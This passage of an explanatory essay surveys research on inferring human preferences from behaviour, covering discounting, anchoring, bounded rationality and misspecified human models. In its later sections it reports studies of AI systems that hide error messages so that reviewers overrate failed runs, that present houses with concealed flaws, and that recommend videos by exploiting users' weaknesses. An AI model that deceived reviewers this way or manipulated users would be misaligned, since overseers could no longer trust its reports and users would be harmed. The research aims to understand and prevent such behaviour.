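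Another suggestion is to assume that people get better at satisfying their preferences with practice. If someone new to both drinks chooses them equally often in the first week and almost always picks tea by the tenth, they probably prefer tea, because if they preferred the other drink, experience would have made their choices worse. This assumption would settle many everyday cases, but it gives the wrong answer for addictions, where people also choose something more and more often.

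### What people say about themselves

People also talk about their preferences and sometimes say that a choice was a mistake, so a natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that these statements provide the missing information. If the tea drinker says "I love tea", the explanation in which they hate it looks much less plausible.

Speaking is behaviour too, so the policy in the proof includes everything a person would say. There is therefore a negated pair on which the person hates tea, drinks it and claims to love it. To rule this out, the learner has to assume that people's statements about what they want are usually true. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's own view of their rationality, because their answers depend on details as trivial as the order of the questions. They cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed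 their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other. People also tend to overlook their own biases.

These findings show that people's statements about their preferences are unreliable in detail, but they don't show that people report their preferences backwards. Someone whose answers change with the order of the questions can still be right that they prefer tea. It is therefore reasonable to assume that sincere statements about ordinary preferences are mostly true, and this assumption has the advantage of applying to each area separately. It is weakest where people have a reason to mislead others or themselves.

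A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker in which Alice can call or fold against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational in both cases, so assuming that Alice is rational doesn't settle which goal she has.

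If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. That works only if a variable named something like "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and brains have no named variables. If Alice is human, an observer could instead watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because observers already assume a great deal about people.

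Even complete knowledge of an agent's code can fail to show which of two opposite preferences it has. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose code makes it press button 0 until an outsider presses a switch, and then button 1 until the switch is pressed again. That code is all there is to know about the agent, but it fits two accounts of what the agent wants. The agent may want to press button 0, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery, or it may want to press button 1, with the switch freeing it from an unwelcome obligation. Because the agent presses exactly one button on every turn, a reward for pressing button 0 is the exact reverse of a reward for pressing button 1.

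### The chocolate auction

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises normative assumptions. They concern which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and a learner can't derive them from observation alone. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) shows their effect in a small example.

A person bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules make it best to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour", and mentions a high or a low number before each sale. Suppose the person bids £9 for milk chocolate after a high number and £7 after a low one, and £5 and £3 respectively for dark chocolate.

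The obvious explanation is that milk chocolate is worth £8 to the person and dark chocolate £4, and that the number shifts their bid by £1 through anchoring, the bias that also appeared in the social security experiment. But the person might instead enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard, which would make the shift a preference. They might even prefer dark chocolate, valuing it at £8 and milk at £4. Their bids would be the same as before if the word "sweet" added £4 and "sour" took £4 off. The effect of the words could also be either a bias or real enjoyment, if chocolate tastes better to the person when it is described pleasantly. Armstrong finds six combinations of preferences and biases that produce identical bids.

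| Underlying taste | Effect of the number | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Enjoyment |

An experiment could distinguish the two preferences, but only with some further premises. The auctioneer could replace "sour" with "savoury" and "sweet" with an equally neutral word. With the prices above, and leaving out the effect of the numbers, a person who prefers milk chocolate would still bid £8 for milk and £4 for dark, while a person who prefers dark would switch to £4 for milk and £8 for dark. Most people would find the result convincing, but it relies on knowing that "sour" puts buyers off and "savoury" doesn't, and on assuming that the new names don't change the person's underlying taste. Without those premises, a learner could conclude that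 the person is perfectly rational and wants different things under different names.

A similar test for anchoring would let the person choose the number. Someone who enjoyed matching the number would pick a low one and enjoy bidding low. Someone with the bias would pick their own valuation if they knew about anchoring, or any number if they didn't. Armstrong points out that this test also assumes a lot, including that people want money and treat one pound like another. He adds that more data of this kind can make the problem worse, because the assumption of full rationality becomes simpler relative to the alternatives as the number of situations grows.

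The chocolate example also shows that the right sign can depend on which preference we choose to count. If the description really changes the person's enjoyment, the milk chocolate labelled "sweet" is worth more to them than the dark chocolate labelled "sour", even though they would prefer the dark chocolate if neither had a label. The bids don't show whether a system should satisfy the preference with the labels or the one without them.

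People agree about some of these assumptions and not about others. *Three anchorings* notes that hardly anyone defends the anchored prices as a real preference for naming numbers one has recently heard. It then describes two chocolate sellers, one ordinarily polite and one very rude. People would probably pay the rude seller less, and the essay predicts more disagreement about whether that is a bias, even though in both cases the price changes after one detail changes.

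How many assumptions a learner would need is an open question. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people would only have to label a few examples. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system with a good grasp of human concepts might need only an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. A more capable learner would help here because it could predict which choices people would call mistakes, so its designers could state their assumption in one sentence instead of writing out every case. They would still have to give the instruction, because the same learner could predict those judgements just as well while treating them as mere noises people make.

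### Knowing people's weaknesses but not their values

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues against teaching a learner about human irrationality before human preferences, even though a learner that knew a person's planner could usually infer their preferences from their behaviour. A system that knows only people's weaknesses can get its way only by exploiting those weaknesses, whereas one that knows what people want has to offer them some of it.

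They illustrate the point with a simulated service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five numbers describing qualities people may enjoy, such as genre and story, and five describing tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each simulated user has five corresponding preferences and five corresponding susceptibilities. The probability that the user watches to the end is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the distance between the video's qualities and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's susceptibilities. The recommender tries only to get videos watched to the end. The user's benefit from watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², so tricks add nothing to it. Doing something else has a value of 0.

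On average across 150 users, a recommender that knew both their preferences and their susceptibilities got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but gave them a benefit of about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best got users to finish only about 46% of the videos, but gave them a benefit of about +3.

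A recommender that began by knowing only the user's preferences and one that began by knowing only the user's susceptibilities started out equally good at getting videos watched, because preferences and susceptibilities enter the formula in the same way. The first did the least harm at the start and did more as it learned the user's susceptibilities. The second began by exploiting those susceptibilities as far as it could, and did less harm as it learned what the user liked. Both ended up close to the recommender that knew everything.

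Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of values, however powerful the system is. Their simulation supports a narrower claim. Starting with knowledge of values gave only a temporary advantage, because the recommender's goal never included the user's benefit. Whether users ended up worse off overall also depends on the value assigned to their other activities in the model. If the benefit formula had used 14 instead of 10, the same recommendations would have left users better off. None of these recommenders had a user's preferences backwards. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge of those preferences did harm, because it used them only to predict what the user would watch.

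## People whose choices run against what they want

People also act against their own preferences when no recommender is exploiting their weaknesses. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A learner can predict this person's behaviour very well and still conclude that they want to smoke. Assuming noisy rationality doesn't prevent this error, because it treats every mistake as random. If mistakes were random, the person would still choose the better option more often in the long run. But a bias pushes the same way each time, so a longer record of smoking makes the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

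### A doughnut from nine steps away and from the door

The bias that Evans and colleagues study most closely is hyperbolic discounting, a psychological model of how people undervalue the future. In its simplest form, an outcome worth u when it arrives is worth u/(1 + delay) now. With the delay in days, someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 is worth $3.44 to them now and the $100 is worth $3.23. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

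Suppose a doughnut gives a person +6 immediately and −10 three steps later, for an undiscounted total of −4. Its value to them depends on how far they are from the shop.

| Steps from the door | Pleasure | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.60 | −0.77 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.20 | −1.25 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | −1.43 | +0.07 |
| 0 | 6.00 | −2.50 | +3.50 |

The person plans to walk past, changes their mind about three steps from the door, and buys the doughnut. If they are noisily rational at the door, with β = 1, they buy 97% of the time. A learner that assumes they plan well infers that the doughnut is worth +3.5 to them. Under the correct value, −4, the learner would expect a purchase only 2% of the time, so it treats every purchase as evidence that the value is positive.

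This reversal is partial, because it affects only some choices. Suppose a pleasure of size a leads to a harm of size b, t steps later. A person takes the pleasure if a is greater than b/(1 + t), but loses overall if b is greater than a. The learner therefore gets the sign wrong when the harm is between a and (1 + t)·a, which for this doughnut means between 6 and 24.

Choices made in advance correctly indicate that the person doesn't want doughnuts, but they are weak evidence. Even nine steps away, where the person's aversion is close to its strongest, they would commit to buying 46% of the time. A learner would need more than 500 such choices to distinguish that rate from 50% by two standard errors. Adding advance choices to the data helps only if the learner also has information about which choices to trust. If it pools equal numbers of advance choices and choices at the door, the purchase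 rate is about 71%, and it still infers that the person wants doughnuts.

Calling this a reversal assumes, as Evans and colleagues do, that the undiscounted total measures what the person really wants. Someone who thought the person's preference at the door was the real one would say that the learner had made no mistake.

### Inferring the preference and the bias together

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers people's biases and preferences at the same time. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice and Beth both like the cafe better overall. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes one of the doughnut shops, and she goes in there instead. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it. Economists call Alice a naive discounter and Beth a sophisticated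 one.

The model assumes that people try to maximise a discounted expected utility, but do so noisily, with α as their reliability. This utility adds up the rewards along the planned route, each divided by 1 + k·d, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. A naive person predicts their later choices by assuming they will weigh rewards as they do now, while a sophisticated person resets the delay to zero when predicting each later choice, which matches what they will actually do. People in the model can also be wrong about which places are open, and they update their beliefs as they walk.

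The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer an explanation for Alice's route. Each candidate explanation combines utilities, beliefs, a type of discounting, and values of k and α. A consistent planner who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop, so the learner infers that Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

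A learner can also explain a person's choices by their false beliefs. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth doesn't know, she may have been on her way there, so the learner gives noodles a high value even though she eats at the cafe. A learner that assumed she knew would infer nothing about noodles from her route, so it would miss her preference but not reverse it. With the two doughnut shops, the same assumption could reverse a preference. Someone who wrongly thinks the nearer shop is closed will walk to the farther one, and a learner that assumes they know it's open will infer that they prefer the farther shop, even if they would have liked the nearer one more.

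Evans and colleagues also gave their learner three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one following Beth's detour to the cafe. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, and a higher probability when the researchers made very erratic behaviour less likely in advance. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. The disagreement doesn't establish which version is backwards, because the person's preference isn't independently known.

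Evans and colleagues tested their model against human judgments, reasoning that people have practice at inferring one another's preferences in familiar settings. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after seeing two earlier walks that suggested she liked the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also favoured those explanations. Temptation is a less likely explanation because it fits the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

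In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but they report a margin of 7 percentage points, so an even split is within the range. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. The result is good evidence that people don't simply count visits, since counting would have favoured doughnuts, but only weak evidence that they inferred a preference for the cafe.

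### Forgetting, and seeing only a few steps ahead

Someone who forgets having locked the door and goes back to check five times looks like someone who values checking. Suppose each check has a value of −1 because of the effort, leaving the door unlocked has a value of −50, and the person's memory fades so quickly that before each check they think there is a 10% chance the door is unlocked. Each check then seems worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 to them. A learner that assumes they remember can explain the first check the same way, but not the other four, because someone who remembered the first check would learn nothing new from the rest. To explain those four, the learner has to give checking itself a positive value, when its true value is −1.

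A system that has learned that a person enjoys checking the lock might leave extra time for it. A system that understood that the person forgets would display a note such as "locked at 8:02". The note also tests which explanation is right, because a forgetful person will stop checking when they see it, while someone who enjoys checking won't. Improving the system's memory would make no difference, because the person is the one who forgets.

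Limited foresight can make a learner badly misjudge a preference without reversing it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who can see at most four steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because a better one is out of sight. A noisily rational person would do that only if the nearby reward were not much smaller. Suppose the rewards are three and eight steps away. A far-sighted person who discounts by 10% per step would choose the nearer reward if it were worth at least 59% of the farther one. If it is worth only 20%, a learner that assumes far-sightedness will greatly overestimate the ratio, but it may still rank the two rewards correctly. In the paper's tests on random environments and a driving task, wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

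Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer people's goals together with how much computation they can do. In their example, a maze player prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it when both are easy to find. When the orange star is equally close but harder to find, the player goes to the blue one. An observer who saw only the harder maze would get the preference backwards. Noisy rationality can't explain the change, because in that model choices depend on what each option is worth, not on how hard it is to find. An observer who knew the player's computational limit could help by giving them a hint at the start.

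In Jacob and colleagues' method, a person's budget is the number of steps their search can run. The method calculates what the person would do with each possible budget, then finds the goals and budget probabilities that make the observed actions most likely. This is practical for search procedures that improve their answer one step at a time, because the calculation for a budget of 20 also produces the results for every smaller budget.

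Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated players with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, in mazes whose five exits had different values. It recovered the budgets almost exactly and predicted 44% of the players' next moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. The noisy-rationality model showed no significant difference between the players. These measures don't show whether the method ranked the exits correctly. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining prediction errors entirely to wrong values for the exits.

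The gains were smaller in their tests on human data. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, the method predicted the right colour 84.0% of the time when they grouped players by skill, against 83.9% for noisy rationality. When they grouped the games by difficulty, it did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best existing approach. The inferred budgets rose sensibly with a chess player's rating and with the time available. But everyone in the chess data wanted to win, so that test couldn't show whether the method avoids learning an unknown goal backwards. The method also covers only limits on search, so explaining the choices of a person who forgets the lock would require a model of memory.

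### Learning the biases from data

A learner that corrects for the wrong bias can also learn a preference backwards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

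Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour. The impossibility proof shows that this can't work without assumptions. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but this still allows the full reversal. To rule it out, they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

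The learner uses a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts what the person will do. When it is given the rewards for 7,000 tasks, it fits the network to the person's behaviour in those tasks, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in 1,000 others. When it is given no rewards, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

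Shah and colleagues also simulated the people, placing them on grids of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or a penalty on seven squares in each grid. They used six kinds of planner, including naive, sophisticated and short-sighted ones, and simulated each with and without random mistakes. They then had a system plan optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it obtained.

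| Method | Average over all 12 planners | Optimal planner | Optimal planner with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learn planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| The same without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume optimality, with exact planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

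Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues still conclude that using a neural network in place of exact planning loses more than it gains, and they cite the 98.1% as evidence. But that comparison involves only the optimal planner. Across all 12, exact planning did worse than either learned planner because it assumes people choose optimally, and that assumption failed badly for some of the people who made random mistakes.

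Without the near-optimal start, the learned reward was nearly useless, with a score of 2.6%, but it wasn't reversed. A reversed reward would send the system to the squares the person most wanted to avoid, giving a score far below zero. The 2.6% is also unlikely to be an average of successful and reversed runs, because the results varied too little between runs. The same version was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. Accurate prediction of a person's behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a system has learned what that person wants.

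These results took thousands of examples on small simulated grids. Shah and colleagues call their first assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, a planner learned from someone's chess games may be little help in predicting how they eat.

### How small errors in the model of a person grow

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias, chosen to do the most harm, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But they also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

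Hong and Bhatia measure error by the Euclidean distance between the true and learned scores, so a large error doesn't always mean that a preference is reversed. Their encouraging result does limit reversals. If the distance is at most e, the gap between any two options' scores can be wrong by at most √2·e. With e = 1, a preference can flip only if the true gap is no more than about 1.42. Skalse and Abate object that the result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that many of Hong and Bhatia's results need a technical condition that may not hold in typical cases.

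Skalse and Abate's theorem about slightly wrong models of behaviour shows that the learned reward can be almost the reverse of the true one, a distance close to 1 on their scale. They also study learners that are wrong about how strongly a person discounts the future, or about how the environment responds to the person's actions. However small either error is, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed between the learned reward and the true one. Most pairs of reward functions are about that far apart, so these two theorems show that the learned reward may be unrelated to the true one, which is a weaker result than a reversal.

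In one of their examples, the learned preference is fully reversed. A person walks on a slippery grid, where choosing "right" moves them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose, using numbers chosen to fit the example, that a diagonal step to the right is worth 2 to them and a straight step to the right is worth −1, with the signs swapped for steps to the left. Straight steps up or down are worth 0. Choosing "right" then has an average value of (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1, while "left" averages −1 and the other two average 0, so the person usually chooses "right". A learner that models the floor as dry infers that they like moving straight to the right. But on a dry floor, where nobody moves diagonally, they would want to go left.

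Few people have preferences like these, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the learner to plausible rewards might rule out such cases, as long as the true reward is still among them. They also note that if people are noisily rational, a learner that misjudges how reliably they choose still gets the order of their preferences right, provided it assumes that they choose better than at random.

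Even a learner with a perfect model of how someone discounts the future can be unable to determine what they want. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), Skalse and Abate illustrate time-inconsistent planning with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30, for an undiscounted gain of 13. With hyperbolic discounting, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 beforehand, so a naive person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. If going home is worth 0, a learner that assumes consistent planning can explain the naive person's behavior only by inferring, wrongly on both counts, that they enjoy buying memberships and would be worse off if they exercised.

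Skalse and Abate prove that knowing how a person discounts the future generally isn't enough to work out what they want. In nearly all environments, many rewards produce identical behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but have different best policies for a consistent planner, unless the two discount the first step equally. Even with unlimited data, the learner can't tell which of these rewards is the person's, so it may recommend a wrong policy. The proof doesn't show that this policy would be close to the opposite of the right one.

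In the doughnut example, a learner may be unable to tell whether the pleasure minus the later harm, without discounting, is positive or negative. If it knows the discounting formula but observes the person only at the door, it learns that the pleasure minus a quarter of the harm equals 3.5. A pleasure of 6 and a harm of 10 fit, with an undiscounted total of −4, but so do a pleasure of 4 and a harm of 2, with a total of +2. If the person can also commit themselves nine steps away, the learner gets a second equation, and only 6 and 10 satisfy both. This works because the learner already knows when the pleasure and harm occur, which the learner in Skalse and Abate's theorem does not.

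### People who are still learning

People also choose badly when they are new to a task. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found that beginners can reveal more about their preferences than experts. Suppose two buttons each yield an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows this, so their choice of button reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples, while one who switches probably wanted a banana.

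The learner can use this information only if it models the person as a beginner. Giles and Chan simulated people learning to cross a five-by-five grid, with a learner that initially gave each of 25 possible rewards a 4% probability. When it modelled the beginners as people with settled habits, the probability of the true reward had barely risen after 181 attempts, so it failed to learn the reward rather than learning it backwards. In most cases it was enough to model people as improving, even if the details of how they improved were wrong. Giles and Chan see the result as a reason to let people practise before recording their choices.

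In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study the same problem mathematically. They consider people who gradually become noisily rational, and people whose average shortfall compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero ("no-regret" learners). For various inference methods in each setting, they prove either a guarantee or that none is possible.

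Under the no-regret condition, a learner can still get a preference backwards from a short record of choices. Suppose a person loses 1 point for each wrong choice between two options, and loses at most 3√n points in total over their first n choices. All of their first nine choices could then be wrong, but at most 30 of the first 100 and 300 of the first 10,000. A learner that counted choices could have the preference backwards after nine, but not after more than 36. More data corrects the error in this example because the mistakes become rarer, whereas the person at the doughnut shop makes the same mistake at the same rate however long the learner watches.

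## Mistakes about what people saw, could choose or were judging

A person can judge soundly and still teach a learner the opposite of what they want if the learner is wrong about the circumstances of the judgement. The person may have seen only part of what happened, had fewer options than the learner assumes, or answered a different question from the one it assumes.

### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

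*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reviewers who compare two runs of an AI system without seeing everything the system did. It represents a reviewer's beliefs as a belief matrix, with a row for each thing the reviewer might see and a column for each thing that might really have happened. Each entry is the probability the reviewer gives to that event after seeing that evidence. The reviewer judges each run by the average true value of the possible events, weighted by these probabilities, and then compares the two averages, with some random error, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

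Suppose a successful run is worth 5 and a failed one 0. Run A hits an error, recovers and succeeds, but the error message stays in the log. Run B fails, but the failure is hidden.

| What the reviewer sees | Belief that the run succeeded | Belief that it failed | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: an error message | 40% | 60% | 2 |
| Run B: no error message | 80% | 20% | 4 |

The reviewer prefers B 88% of the time, because σ(4 − 2) is 0.88. Ordinary preference training assumes that the reviewer saw the runs themselves, so it learns that B is worth 2 more than A, although B is worth 5 less. A reviewer who saw everything would choose B less than 1% of the time under the true values, so the learner treats each choice of B as strong evidence for the wrong order. More comparisons of the same kind increase its confidence in that order. Lang and colleagues prove that if each event always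 produces the same evidence, a learner with unlimited comparisons ends up valuing runs exactly by how good they look. The same applies to DPO.

They call it an overestimation error when a run looks better than it is, and an underestimation error when it looks worse. The reviewer overestimates run B by 4 and underestimates run A by 3. Training can exploit either error. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better and the reviewer overestimates it more on average. It shows overjustification if the reviewer underestimates it less but it is really worse. A PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next, is overjustifying. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead.

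If training finds a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the policy it finds must show at least one of the two. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy with a higher apparent value and a lower true value must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

Lang and colleagues analyze a case in which an AI installs software and a reviewer reads the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The AI can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The AI can also add a command that hides error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver,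 the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI hid a failure and a 50% chance that it never tried to install CUDA.

| Policy | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, which is a partial reversal. A hidden failure has a total value of −5, worse than the −4 of an open one, but it looks like −2 to the reviewer.

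A more suspicious reviewer can fix this case, because hiding errors looks worse than showing them once the reviewer thinks a hidden failure is more than five-in-six likely. But if the installation works only 10% of the time, stopping after the driver is best, and no level of suspicion leads the AI to do that. A hidden failure looks exactly like stopping, and the occasional success looks much better, so hiding errors always looks better than stopping. If the reviewer is 90% sure that a bare log means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, trying and hiding errors −2.9, and trying and showing them −2.5. The AI therefore overjustifies, attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

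These examples are deliberately simple, and their reviewers are simulated. Lang and colleagues mention a real case from 2017, in which people evaluating a simulated robot hand misread its movements. They also cite later experiments in which deceptive behaviour emerged when human evaluators had limited time or information.

### When the learner knows what the reviewer believed

A learner given the reviewer's beliefs could sometimes work out the right values from the same misleading comparisons. In the example of runs A and B, the 88% preference implies a margin of 2, and the reviewer is 40 percentage points more confident in run B's success than in run A's. If success is worth v more than failure, then 0.4·v = 2, so v = 5, which is correct.

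The sign of this answer depends on the beliefs the learner attributes to the reviewer. If it assumed the reviewer trusted a clean log only 20% of the time, it would solve −0.2·v = 2 and conclude that success is worth 10 less than failure, which is a full reversal. More comparisons would only reinforce this conclusion. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the belief matrix causes only a small error in the inferred values, provided the comparisons would determine the values if the matrix were right.

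Even unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the reviewer sometimes aren't enough to determine the values. The comparisons reveal only the average in each row of the belief matrix, so they can't detect a change to the values that leaves every average the same. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of such changes that could come from giving each state of the world its own reward. This set is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the belief matrix and **Γ** adds up the rewards of the states in a run.

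In the CUDA case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI switched off error messages. Either way, the success is worth 11 in total. If the reviewer thinks the two cases are equally likely, their average value is 11, but values of 21 with error messages off and 1 with them on would give the same average. A learner that settled on those values would hide errors, and comparing more logs could never reveal the mistake.

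In another example, the AI installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log shows nothing about NumPy if the installation succeeds or if the AI never tries it. The AI can instead print a long report, which the reviewer doesn't want. Ordinary training leads the AI to skip the installation if the reviewer is too trusting, and to print the report if the reviewer is too suspicious. A learner that knows the reviewer's beliefs can recover the right values. It can work out from other logs what skipping the installation is worth, and then calculate the value of a silent success from the reviewer's rating of the silent log, which is an average of the two.

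Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in four versions of these two examples. The ordinary learner never found the best policy, while the one that knew the reviewer's beliefs found it in three of the four. In the fourth, it still hid errors because of the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ambiguity was present there too. The tests also supplied the reviewer's exact beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. Real reviewers don't hold beliefs about the complete state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what reviewers expect about the few features that matter to them.

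Different feedback could avoid the need for such a model. Developers could pay for reviewers to see some runs in full and combine those judgements with cheaper ones based on partial views. Reviewers could also question the AI about what it did, though this works only if it answers truthfully and they understand its answers. An ideal reviewer who knew exactly how the AI behaves would judge its policy correctly on average even without a log, but reviewers usually compare runs because they don't already know how it behaves.

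### A house with hidden flaws

A similar mistake can occur when the learner chooses what the person sees. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and an AI play a game in which they share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI learns about the reward from the person's moves, assuming that the person plays their part in the best joint strategy.

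Suppose the AI builds houses, and the person either approves each one or has it torn down. The AI can present a house honestly, with any flaws visible, or manipulatively, with the flaws hidden. It doesn't know whether the person minds being manipulated.

| House | Person approves | Person has it torn down |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 |
| Manipulative, if the person hates manipulation | −100 | 0 |
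| Manipulative, if the person likes manipulation | 11 | 0 |

The AI manages to build a flawless house 80% of the time, but it can hide flaws every time. If the person has honest houses with flaws torn down, honest building earns 8 on average. Suppose the AI initially thinks the person is equally likely to hate or like manipulation. It expects a person who hates manipulation to have a manipulative house torn down, for a reward of 0, and one who likes manipulation to approve it, for 11. The expected reward for a manipulative house is therefore 5.5, only 2.5 less than for an honest one, and the person's response should reveal their attitude. By this calculation, building one as a test is worthwhile if the AI expects to build at least three houses.

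The person approves the house because they can't see the flaws, so the assumption of optimal play fails. The AI assigns zero probability to someone who hates manipulation approving the house, so a single approval makes it certain that the person likes manipulation. It then builds every house the same way, counting a gain of 11 for each when the person actually loses 100, and every further approval seems to confirm its conclusion.

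A learner that understood the situation would expect approval from both kinds of person, so getting it would leave the learner at even odds. Better predictions alone don't prevent the error. The AI may correctly predict that people always approve houses with hidden flaws, but the reversal still occurs if it interprets each approval as an optimal move. Ordinary random mistakes and slight biases are less dangerous in this setup, because the learner still moves towards the right reward. The AI could learn the person's real attitude by revealing the flaws before they decide.

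Assuming that people act optimally can also stop a learner from ever seeing the evidence against its conclusion. Suppose someone wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but gives up because they can't do it without a hint. A learner that makes this assumption treats them as able to solve the puzzle, so it concludes that they don't want to. If giving a hint carries even a small penalty, the learner never gives one, so it never sees the person use a hint and solve the puzzle.

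### Options the person did not have

The puzzle-solver gave up because they could not solve the puzzle alone. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learner's model wrongly includes an action the person could not take, the learner may infer that the person strongly values not taking it. For example, suppose someone without a car spends an hour on the bus every day. If the learner's model includes the option of driving, the learner may infer that this person loves long journeys.

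Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan (2020) classified such errors within the same framework as Jeon and colleagues' formula, in which the probability of a choice depends on the other options. They sorted the errors by whether the best option was really available to the person, and by how the learner's list of options differs from the real one.

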